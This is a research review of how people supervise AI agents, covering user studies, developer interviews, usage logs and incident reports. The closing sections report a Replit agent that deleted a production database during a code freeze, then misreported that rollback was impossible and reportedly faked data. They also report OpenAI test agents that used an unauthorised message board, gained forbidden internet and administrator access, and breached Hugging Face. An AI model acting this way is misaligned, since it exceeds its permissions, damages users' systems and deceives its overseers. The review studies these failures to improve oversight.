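|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
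| Time when reviewers caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and only narrowly. The researchers conclude that people found errors faster with the combined display. Their best estimate is 41 seconds faster, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

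The reported averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from right answers, of which reviewers rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the combined one. In the refund calculation's terms, the combined display may have lowered *c*, the cost of a check, but *d*, the chance of finding an error, stayed at 54%. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Some participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed any difference between the displays.

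The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have used the ratings to choose which approvals to recheck. With the combined display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so the ratings no longer helped identify mistaken approvals.

This result is fragile too. It rests on 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and the calculation treats them as independent although some came from the same person. Its interval is also the only one of the six in the table that excludes zero. But the result has a plausible explanation. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. One participant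 remarked that a tick makes the agent look completely certain.

### What reviewers wanted to know

Across the second and third studies, reviewers asked for several kinds of information that a list of actions usually leaves out.

The reviewers especially valued the assumptions, because these showed that the agent could have done something else. One praised the combined display for stating, in a routine-looking question about dogs, that the agent had picked the most common breed. In the ordinary display, finding this would have meant reading a lot of text. Some wanted the most important assumptions at the top. Two were suspicious of very short lists, since these probably left something out.

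Reviewers also wanted to see the alternatives the agent had not pursued. One said that citations let the reader check the sources the agent used but not the ones it ignored. Another could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. Reviewers cared about source quality too, and worried when the agent relied on an AI-generated search summary or the title of a page it had never opened.

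Participants wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and why. One ranked the checklist first because the other designs made the agent seem confident when it had found nothing. The second study's checklist left a requirement unticked both when the agent had no evidence and when the evidence was against it, so the third study's checklist separated "unknown" from "contradicted".

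The distinction matters because the supervisor has to respond differently. In the invented refund case, the checklist might look like this:

| Item | Status | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has not already refunded part of this order | Contradicted: a colleague paid €60 | Correct the amount |
| The customer sent a photograph | Unknown: the agent couldn't open the attachment | Open it, or ask her to send it again |
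| The complaint is about the March machine | Assumption: she also bought one in June for €180 | Ask her which machine broke |

If the second item simply lacked a tick, the supervisor might reject the refund although the photograph was in the customer's message.

These requests don't prove that the information works. The combined display already included the assumptions and the separate symbols, and reviewers still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. A designer could try filling in the status of each requirement from a source outside the agent, such as the shop's payment records. This would give a supervisor better reason to trust a green tick, though the study didn't test it.

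The agent will also never know everything that makes an answer right for a particular person. When participants noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, one wanted the average, another the highest price, and a third the weekend price. Some participants changed their goals after seeing the options. Some accepted small mistakes, including one who knew that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Asking people about every such choice would exhaust them, so the researchers suggest that the agent interrupt them only for the important ones and display the rest as assumptions.

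### Editing the plan before it runs

Checking a plan takes less reading than checking a full trace, and people can do it before the agent causes any damage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people make good use of the chance to check a plan. The 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed.

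About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the agent's plan before the agent began. Independently, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Editing did not make people better judges of a plan. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and their answer counted as correct if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups were correct about 50% of the time. They trusted the good plans 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group, but distrusted the flawed ones only 3% to 27% of the time. Most people apparently trusted almost any plan that looked orderly.

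The next table compares the two groups that could not intervene after the agent had started. The researchers rated the quality of each plan from 1 to 5.

| Task | Plan quality without editing | Plan quality with editing | Correct result without editing | Correct result with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
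| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

The currency exchange plan was the only flawed plan that editing improved. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left out one transaction. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting steps, yet nine out of ten still ended with the wrong result. Editing also made all three good plans worse on average. Across all four groups, the change in correct results was statistically significant only for the currency task, where editing helped, and the alarm task, where it did harm.

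As agents improve, people will see fewer flawed plans that they could fix and more good plans that they could make worse. If they keep editing in the same way, the benefits of editing will shrink relative to the harms.

The measure of trust has a weakness because He and colleagues asked people whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but marked their answers by the quality of the plan. The credit-card plan counted as flawed, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted that plan were not being especially gullible. Anyone who trusted the plan for Japan was marked correct, although the agent nearly always failed to carry it out properly.

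A supervisor can't tell from a good plan whether the agent will carry it out correctly. The plan for the trip was good, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of all 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

People who could correct each action had a better chance of catching such errors. On the trip task, they got the right result about 23% of the time, significantly more often than those who couldn't intervene, at about 5%. Most still ended with the wrong result, even though they could compare the chosen itinerary with the request. On the other tasks, intervening during the work made no significant difference to the final result.

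Both kinds of involvement made the work more demanding and left people less confident. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because the plans looked fine, and would have preferred to run a plan, see the result and then revise it. The experiment did not let people return to the plan once the agent had started.

### When the person knows something the agent doesn't

Editing a plan may be more useful for adding information than for finding faults. In the first Magentic-UI study, seven of the 12 participants edited plans to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a laptop charger and knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one. The agent's plan to search a large online shop is reasonable, but the buyer can improve it by adding one sentence.

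In a simulated test of plan editing, Mozannar and colleagues gave Magentic-UI 162 research questions and had a second language model play the user. The simulated user ran on the same model as the agent but also had a human-written plan for solving each question. With this user's help, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The test is optimistic because few supervisors have a worked solution. The simulated user also answered the question itself in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave no answer.

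Even a well-informed person can't add everything to the plan at the start. Someone who approved a plan to "look up ticket prices" probably wouldn't foresee the residency box or the missing youth price. The agent discovers such choices as it works, so it has to tell the person about them then or record them for later.

### Communication failures in Collaborative Gym

Agents often do this badly, according to *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 99 people worked with an agent in 150 sessions, planning trips, writing about earlier research for a paper, or analysing tables of data. The person and the agent shared a workspace and a chat window, and either could act or send a message at any time. The researchers then read all the sessions and marked what had gone wrong.

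| Type of failure | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Communication, such as not reporting progress or summarising an action badly | 65% |
| Situational awareness, such as ignoring earlier messages or repeating a question | 40% |
| Planning, such as repeating or leaving out actions | 39% |
| Awareness of the tools and limits of the workspace | 28% |
| Adapting to the person's preferences | 16% |

A session could contain several types. "Situational awareness" here means the agent's grasp of the shared work, not the supervisor's. The two are connected because a person can't correct a misunderstanding the agent never reveals. In one session, the agent didn't report what it was doing and then summarised its actions incorrectly, which confused the person.

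The percentages count faults in the agent's behaviour, so they don't show how often someone approved a wrong result because of a poor update. The agent used GPT-4o, and newer models may keep people better informed.

Despite these failures, a person and an agent working together usually produced better results than an agent working alone. Human judges preferred the joint result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of the texts about earlier research. The joint work also benefited from whatever the person explained later, while the agent working alone had only the original request.

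Shao and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a person can step in. Twenty professional travel planners and 20 data analysts used the same agent twice, once taking turns with it and once with both free to act at any time. In each profession, 70% preferred the freer version, and participants were more satisfied with it. The quality of the work differed only slightly, with travel plans scoring 0.84 in the freer version and 0.81 with turn-taking. One participant liked being able to guide the agent at any point, but another still wanted it to ask for help when it ran into an error, and to keep working while it waited for the answer.

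## Interviews, fieldwork and usage records from people who supervise agents

In most of these experiments, participants judged work that researchers had chosen, often done by an agent they had never used. At work, people decide which tasks to give an agent, what it may do and how closely to watch it. In interviews, developers said they put much of their effort into preparation and read only part of what the agent showed them. Usage records from one company show that people approved nearly every action the agent asked about, but not whether those approvals were right. Developers also can't report errors they never noticed.

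### Seventeen developers

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The researchers and 12 of the participants worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe somewhat older agents. The researchers asked what participants did before, during and after the agent's work, and identified four forms of oversight.

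| Form of oversight | Information developers used | What they lacked | How they saved effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Knowledge of the project and of the agent's earlier failures | How the agent reasons, and what happens to the data it receives | Kept the default settings |
| Planning with the agent | A draft plan, and a sense of what the agent usually gets wrong | How much detail the agent needs | Wrote the central piece of code instead of explaining it |
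| Watching it run | Action logs, reasoning text and the length of the run | A reliable account of why the agent acted | Skimmed the text or skipped this stage |
| Reviewing afterwards | Lists of code changes, test results and summaries | A close understanding of code they hadn't written | Relied on the plan, the tests or a quick look |

Developers who set limits often based them on past failures. One kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. A rule like this can replace a warning on the display, because nobody has to remember it when approving an action. The refund shop could similarly block any payment that sends the voucher part of an order to a bank card. But some developers had little control over the settings. One used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't know who had chosen the model.

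When planning, developers had trouble predicting what the agent would fail to infer. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might write code for exactly that trip, while an experienced programmer would let the user choose how long to stop. Another developer told agents to use Python even when that seemed obvious. Developers also divided large tasks into small pieces they could test separately, so that mistakes would be easier to find.

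This may explain why they rarely watched the agent work. The agent finished many of the pieces in less than a minute, so they could wait for the result. When they suspected trouble, it was often because a run or conversation had gone on unusually long, which was also a sign of failure in the agents that Hathidara trained. Some found that correcting the agent halfway through didn't work well, and one developer would instead stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Starting a longer task again would waste more time, so watching might be more worthwhile.

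Developers put more effort into review when other people depended on the code. One developer read every line because colleagues would rely on his explanation of how it worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing unfamiliar code was slow. A developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent quite a bit of time finding where to do it. If the agent made the change instead, developers felt they had to review everything again, because it might have altered other parts of the code.

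### Four shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers took when reviewing finished work, and regard them as necessary adaptations to the amount of material. Some are sensible when a check takes more effort than it is likely to save, but the experiments described earlier show how each of the four can fail.

Some developers treated a good plan as evidence of good work, but in the experiment by He and colleagues, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the defects that passed the automatic checks. One developer suggested that, with good enough tests, people could stop reading the code altogether. They would then have to check that the tests covered everything they wanted. An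 agent that writes both the program and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

Developers also skimmed code and explanations for anything out of place. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but a wrong number in a sensible calculation may look normal. Some developers trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit".

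Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement can be useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly agreed on wrong forecasts.

The interviews don't show how many errors each shortcut let through, so we can't tell from them which shortcuts are worth using. They also rely on people's accounts of their own habits, and a developer who claims to read every line may do so less often when a deadline is close.

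### Fruit flies and the right answer by the wrong method

In a biology laboratory, researchers could compare the agent's work with an established method. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describe a team that tests whether coding agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four components:

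- *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it fails.
- *Observation* means seeing its actions and being able to interpret them.
- *Control* means being able to direct and limit its work.
- *Intervention* means stepping in soon enough to fix a problem.

The first three make the fourth possible, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh say that builders often add such buttons anyway, because adding them is easier than giving people a usable account of the agent's work.

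One of the laboratory's tasks shows what a person needs for an *audit*, a review after the work is done. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check.

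Suppose three flies move at 5, 10 and 15 millimetres per second. The average is 10, and an agent that measures only the second fly gets the same answer. If the third fly moves at 30 instead, the average is 15, but the agent still reports 10. To catch this error, a reviewer has to know that the method requires a speed for every fly and see whether the agent calculated each one.

A complete log may not help much, because the relevant step is hard to find. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them.

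For *monitoring*, or watching the agent as it works, the report suggests showing a few signs that are meaningful for the task. In another exercise, the agent had to label each moment of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher used a graph with one line for each front leg. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so a biologist can check at a glance that one line falls when the other rises.

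The graph wouldn't reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, each label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes, and the graph may still look fine. The person also has to know that this kind of transfer is risky. The team examined runs after they had finished, so the example shows what a useful sign might look like, but not whether someone would notice it in time to stop an agent.

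*Steering* is the guidance and limits that people give an agent before it starts work. The team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the request. A minimal request contained the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal request but cost more to run. Writing the longer request also takes the scientist's time and requires knowing which details the agent would otherwise get wrong.

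These scientists were evaluating agents, so they probably looked for faults more persistently than people who just need a result. The study also isn't fully independent of the developer interviews, because Samir Passi is an author of both. Still, the proxy fly is a documented case in which someone who saw only the final answer would have missed a serious mistake.

### What usage records show

Logs can cover far more people than interviews can, and they don't depend on memory. Anthropic used them to study how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

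More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions.

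An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught an error. The company had Claude classify the reasons in a large sample.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
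| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify the request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

Only 11% of Claude's stops were mainly requests for approval or confirmation. More often, the person had to choose between approaches or supply something the agent lacked, so an "approve" button would not have been enough. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests it has some ability to recognise when it needs help, though Anthropic acknowledges it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

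People seem to treat requests to approve a plan differently from requests to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to perform an action but reject 39% of plans. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Users may approve so many actions because they click carelessly, as Anthropic suspects, or because most actions are harmless. They may reject a plan because it is faulty or because it reminds them of something they forgot to ask for.

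The company had to plant dangerous actions to find out whether people catch them. An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a *classifier* to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

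The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In terms of the refund calculation, *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, started low and seems to have fallen during the session.

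The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test, though a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic was also using the result to justify a change to its own product.

Its February study has a similar limitation, since the company again measured its own products and used its own model, Claude, to classify the records. In customers' traffic, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. But when staff checked a sample by hand, they found that Claude had sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when there was none.

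Researchers could check such findings against other collections of logs. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains real sessions with coding agents and distinguishes corrections, rejections and reports that something still doesn't work. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, which describes a project, but the agent began installing software. The user could tell from that step alone that the agent was wrong, and interrupted it to repeat the request word for word.

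*AgentLogs* (2026) notes that SWE-chat covers only a few hundred projects and is biased towards successful work, because developers had to install a recording tool and save its records. AgentLogs itself covers hundreds of thousands of sessions, nearly all with GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Its logs contain the request, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its result. Researchers can use the logs to study what the agent did and how the developer responded, but they can't reliably tell how much of the trace the developer read.

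### What people ask for and what they read

In the interviews, some developers complained that they didn't know how the agent reasoned, but most never made a point of looking at its reasoning text. One loved having the text but didn't read all of it and cared only about the result. Experienced developers said that a file of standing instructions greatly improved the agent's work, but participants mostly relied on individual requests.

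Magentic-UI's reviewers valued its most detailed display but rarely consulted the full trace when they had a shorter one. People may value detail because it lets them look something up when they become suspicious. If so, designers should keep the full record available without assuming anyone has read it.

Removing information just because people seldom open it would also be a mistake. A payment history that the refund supervisor opens in one case out of 100 may prevent the most expensive error of the month. A company could record which items reviewers open, recheck a sample of their decisions, and see which items they had opened before catching an error. This would be better evidence than a list of what reviewers request, though it wouldn't prove that the information helped, because reviewers who already suspect an error may open more items.

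### Supervising several agents at once

Following agents' work becomes harder when one person runs several. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an opinion article from the Swedish research institute RISE, one researcher describes having seven agents open in separate windows. His colleague says that such an interface doesn't show what each agent is doing, how far it has got or how its work relates to the others' work.

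The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a customer's machine arrives late and damaged. The agent that handles late deliveries proposes a €60 refund, and the agent that handles damaged goods proposes €240. Each refund looks reasonable on its own, but together they exceed the price of the machine. The supervisor needs to see that both agents are working on the same order.

The time it takes to catch up on each run also limits how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, three for catching up and two for the decision. A full cycle takes 25 minutes, so one person can keep five agents busy. If a better summary cuts catching up to one minute, each agent needs three minutes of attention in a 23-minute cycle, so the same person can supervise seven. The time saved would go to the extra agents, and the supervisor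 would still spend only two minutes on each decision.

A useful summary would state the agent's goal, what has changed since the supervisor last looked, what the agent has assumed, and what it will do next or is waiting for. The supervisor should probably hear about irreversible actions and conflicts between agents first, then choices that block the work, then runs that are taking unusually long, and routine progress last.

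*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for supervising several coding agents at once. The study first looked at 14 developers who regularly worked this way and found that coordinating and monitoring the agents was already a burden. Another 16 developers then did matched tasks with and without the tool. They reported that it improved their awareness of the situation and made it easier to pick up where they had left off, and they felt comfortable supervising more sessions. These ratings are encouraging, but a person can feel comfortable with more agents while missing more of their errors.

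### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about industrial automation:

1. The agent does most of the work, so the person gets less practice and knows less about the current case.
2. Long series of routine requests tire the person, who begins to approve them with less thought.
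3. The developer treats these approvals as signs of success and may train the agent on them.
4. The agent learns to produce confident, easily skimmed output, which makes people check even less.

The evidence is strongest for the second step. In Anthropic's planted-command test, people who had already answered many requests blocked fewer dangerous ones. This fits fatigue or habit within a session, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

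For the first step, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link using AI and automation to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers found agents' code hard to understand. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's skills had declined. The third and fourth steps describe a risk, and Mitchell and colleagues present no case in which the whole cycle has occurred.

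Usage records don't show whether users' skills are fading. If they were, users might interrupt less as they gained experience, but Claude Code users interrupted more. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. To test for a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and measure how well they work and find errors without an agent.

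Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must follow and authorise. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better displays will solve the problem, but they point out that a display alone can't prevent fatigue in a long session or give an untrained person the right expertise.

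It therefore recommends changing the work as well as the screen. Supervisors could regularly do the underlying task without AI, record their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks and rotate between tasks. In the refund shop, staff might settle some claims themselves each week to stay familiar with the rules and with customers' usual problems.

The paper also suggests planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. If the shop planted 20 wrong refunds in a month, without paying them out, and a supervisor caught eight, it would estimate *d* at 40%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, but the shop would no longer have to guess. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Supervisors who know about the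 test may also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

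## Accidents and incidents in which the supervisor lacked information

Planted errors can show how often supervisors miss a problem, but researchers rely on accident and incident reports to learn how a real failure unfolds. These reports sometimes let them compare what a system had detected with what the person in charge could see at the same moment. In a fatal car crash in 2018, the deletion of a database in 2025 and a breach of another company's servers in 2026, important information reached the people responsible too late or was false. Better information would probably have helped in each case, but might not have been enough in any.

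### A pedestrian's death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and camera videos. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

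| Seconds before impact | What the system detected and did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as "other" and assumed it was standing still | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified it as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
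| 1.5 | Reclassified it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified it as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Looked up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer left |

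The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over. But no alarm sounded when the delay began, so an operator who hadn't seen the danger herself couldn't know that the system was delaying its response.

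The operator's tablet displayed the car's route and movement but didn't alert her to the object ahead, so she lacked situation information about what the system had detected. She also didn't see the unstable classification, which was a sign of low agent confidence. The failure indicator, an alarm for the emergency, came a second late. A rationale would not have helped, because nobody could have read it in time.

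The alarm would have had to sound much earlier for the operator to avoid hitting the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last curve, or about two seconds before the actual impact. An alarm when the delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, could at best have helped the operator reduce the car's speed when it hit her. An alarm about the unstable classification might have sounded 3.8 seconds before impact, leaving 1.8 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. But it would probably also have sounded for many harmless objects, and operators might have learned to ignore it.

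The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber disabled them whenever the car was driving itself, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and was travelling at less than 10 mph when it hit her in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real results could have been worse. The simulation suggests that automatic braking would have helped more than a better warning.

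The operator could also have seen the pedestrian without a display, because street lamps lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation, the problem that Bainbridge had described in control rooms.

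Uber's safety practices contributed too. About five months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, after the tablet made it easier to record unusual events. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. The few reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use. The company therefore had evidence that operators weren't always watching the road, but its emergency plan assumed they were.

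After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and removed the one-second delay. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. This system detects failures by the operator rather than by the automation.

### The Replit deletion

Unlike the Tempe operator, who could have seen the danger by looking up, Jason Lemkin seems to have learned what his coding agent was doing only after it had done the damage. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using an agent from Replit to build an app in July 2025. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction in force at the time, "always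 show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the program.

During the freeze, the agent deleted the live (*production*) database. The user found the damage when he returned to the project, according to the press account *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Most of what the public knows comes from his posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed only part of the user's account.

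| | What Lemkin reported | What Masad said |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | The agent deleted the production database during a freeze and against his instructions | The agent had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible" |
| The freeze | The agent ignored it | The company had heard the complaint about code freezes "loud and clear" |
| Recovery | The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but it worked | The company had backups |
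| False data | The agent had invented data and reports to cover up bugs | His public post did not confirm this |

Masad also promised a refund and an internal investigation, as NDTV reported.

Before the deletion, Lemkin lacked situation information about the agent's next step. Afterwards, the agent gave him false information about recovery, telling him that it had destroyed every version of the database. According to Replit's description of the rollback function, quoted in The Stack, rollback also covered changes to the database. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on the data or spent days rebuilding it. Sterz and colleagues count knowledge of the available interventions as part of epistemic access, and the agent misinformed Lemkin about the most important one, rollback.

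Lemkin checked and got his data back. LatestLY reports that he posted that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated as fact the agent's claim that he couldn't roll back the changes, shortly before reporting Masad's statement about backups.

When Lemkin asked why it had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reports. It also rated the data loss at 95 on a scale of 100, although the data turned out to be recoverable. Neither answer is good evidence, because a model's explanation can be unfaithful, and the agent was responding to an angry user. A reliable account would have to come from a log of the commands the agent ran and the instructions it received before each one.

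Showing Lemkin the planned deletion would have helped only if the agent had been unable to proceed without his approval. He had asked to see all changes first, but the agent could still run the command without showing him. Even a mandatory approval step might have failed, since most people in Anthropic's planted-command test let the dangerous command through.

Replit's main remedies limited what the agent could do. The company began automatically separating test databases from production databases, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. With separate databases, a bad command that the supervisor misses damages test data rather than customer records.

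### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their cybersecurity skills internally, and they weren't supposed to have internet access.

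Several teams were supervising in this case, and they held different pieces of the information. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report, the breach took place between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the problems in early July were not aware of the board |
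| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | They took the service offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
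| 17 July | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff began to investigate, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Login details found in the investigation matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI told Hugging Face and shut down the tests |

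The first observation came more than six weeks before the breach. Responders also knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of the outage response still didn't know about it eight days later. OpenAI therefore had a failure indicator, but the people deciding whether to resume the tests had only part of it. They saw a damaged service and repaired it. If they had also known about the message board and the forbidden internet access, they would have had more reason to ask whether repairs were enough.

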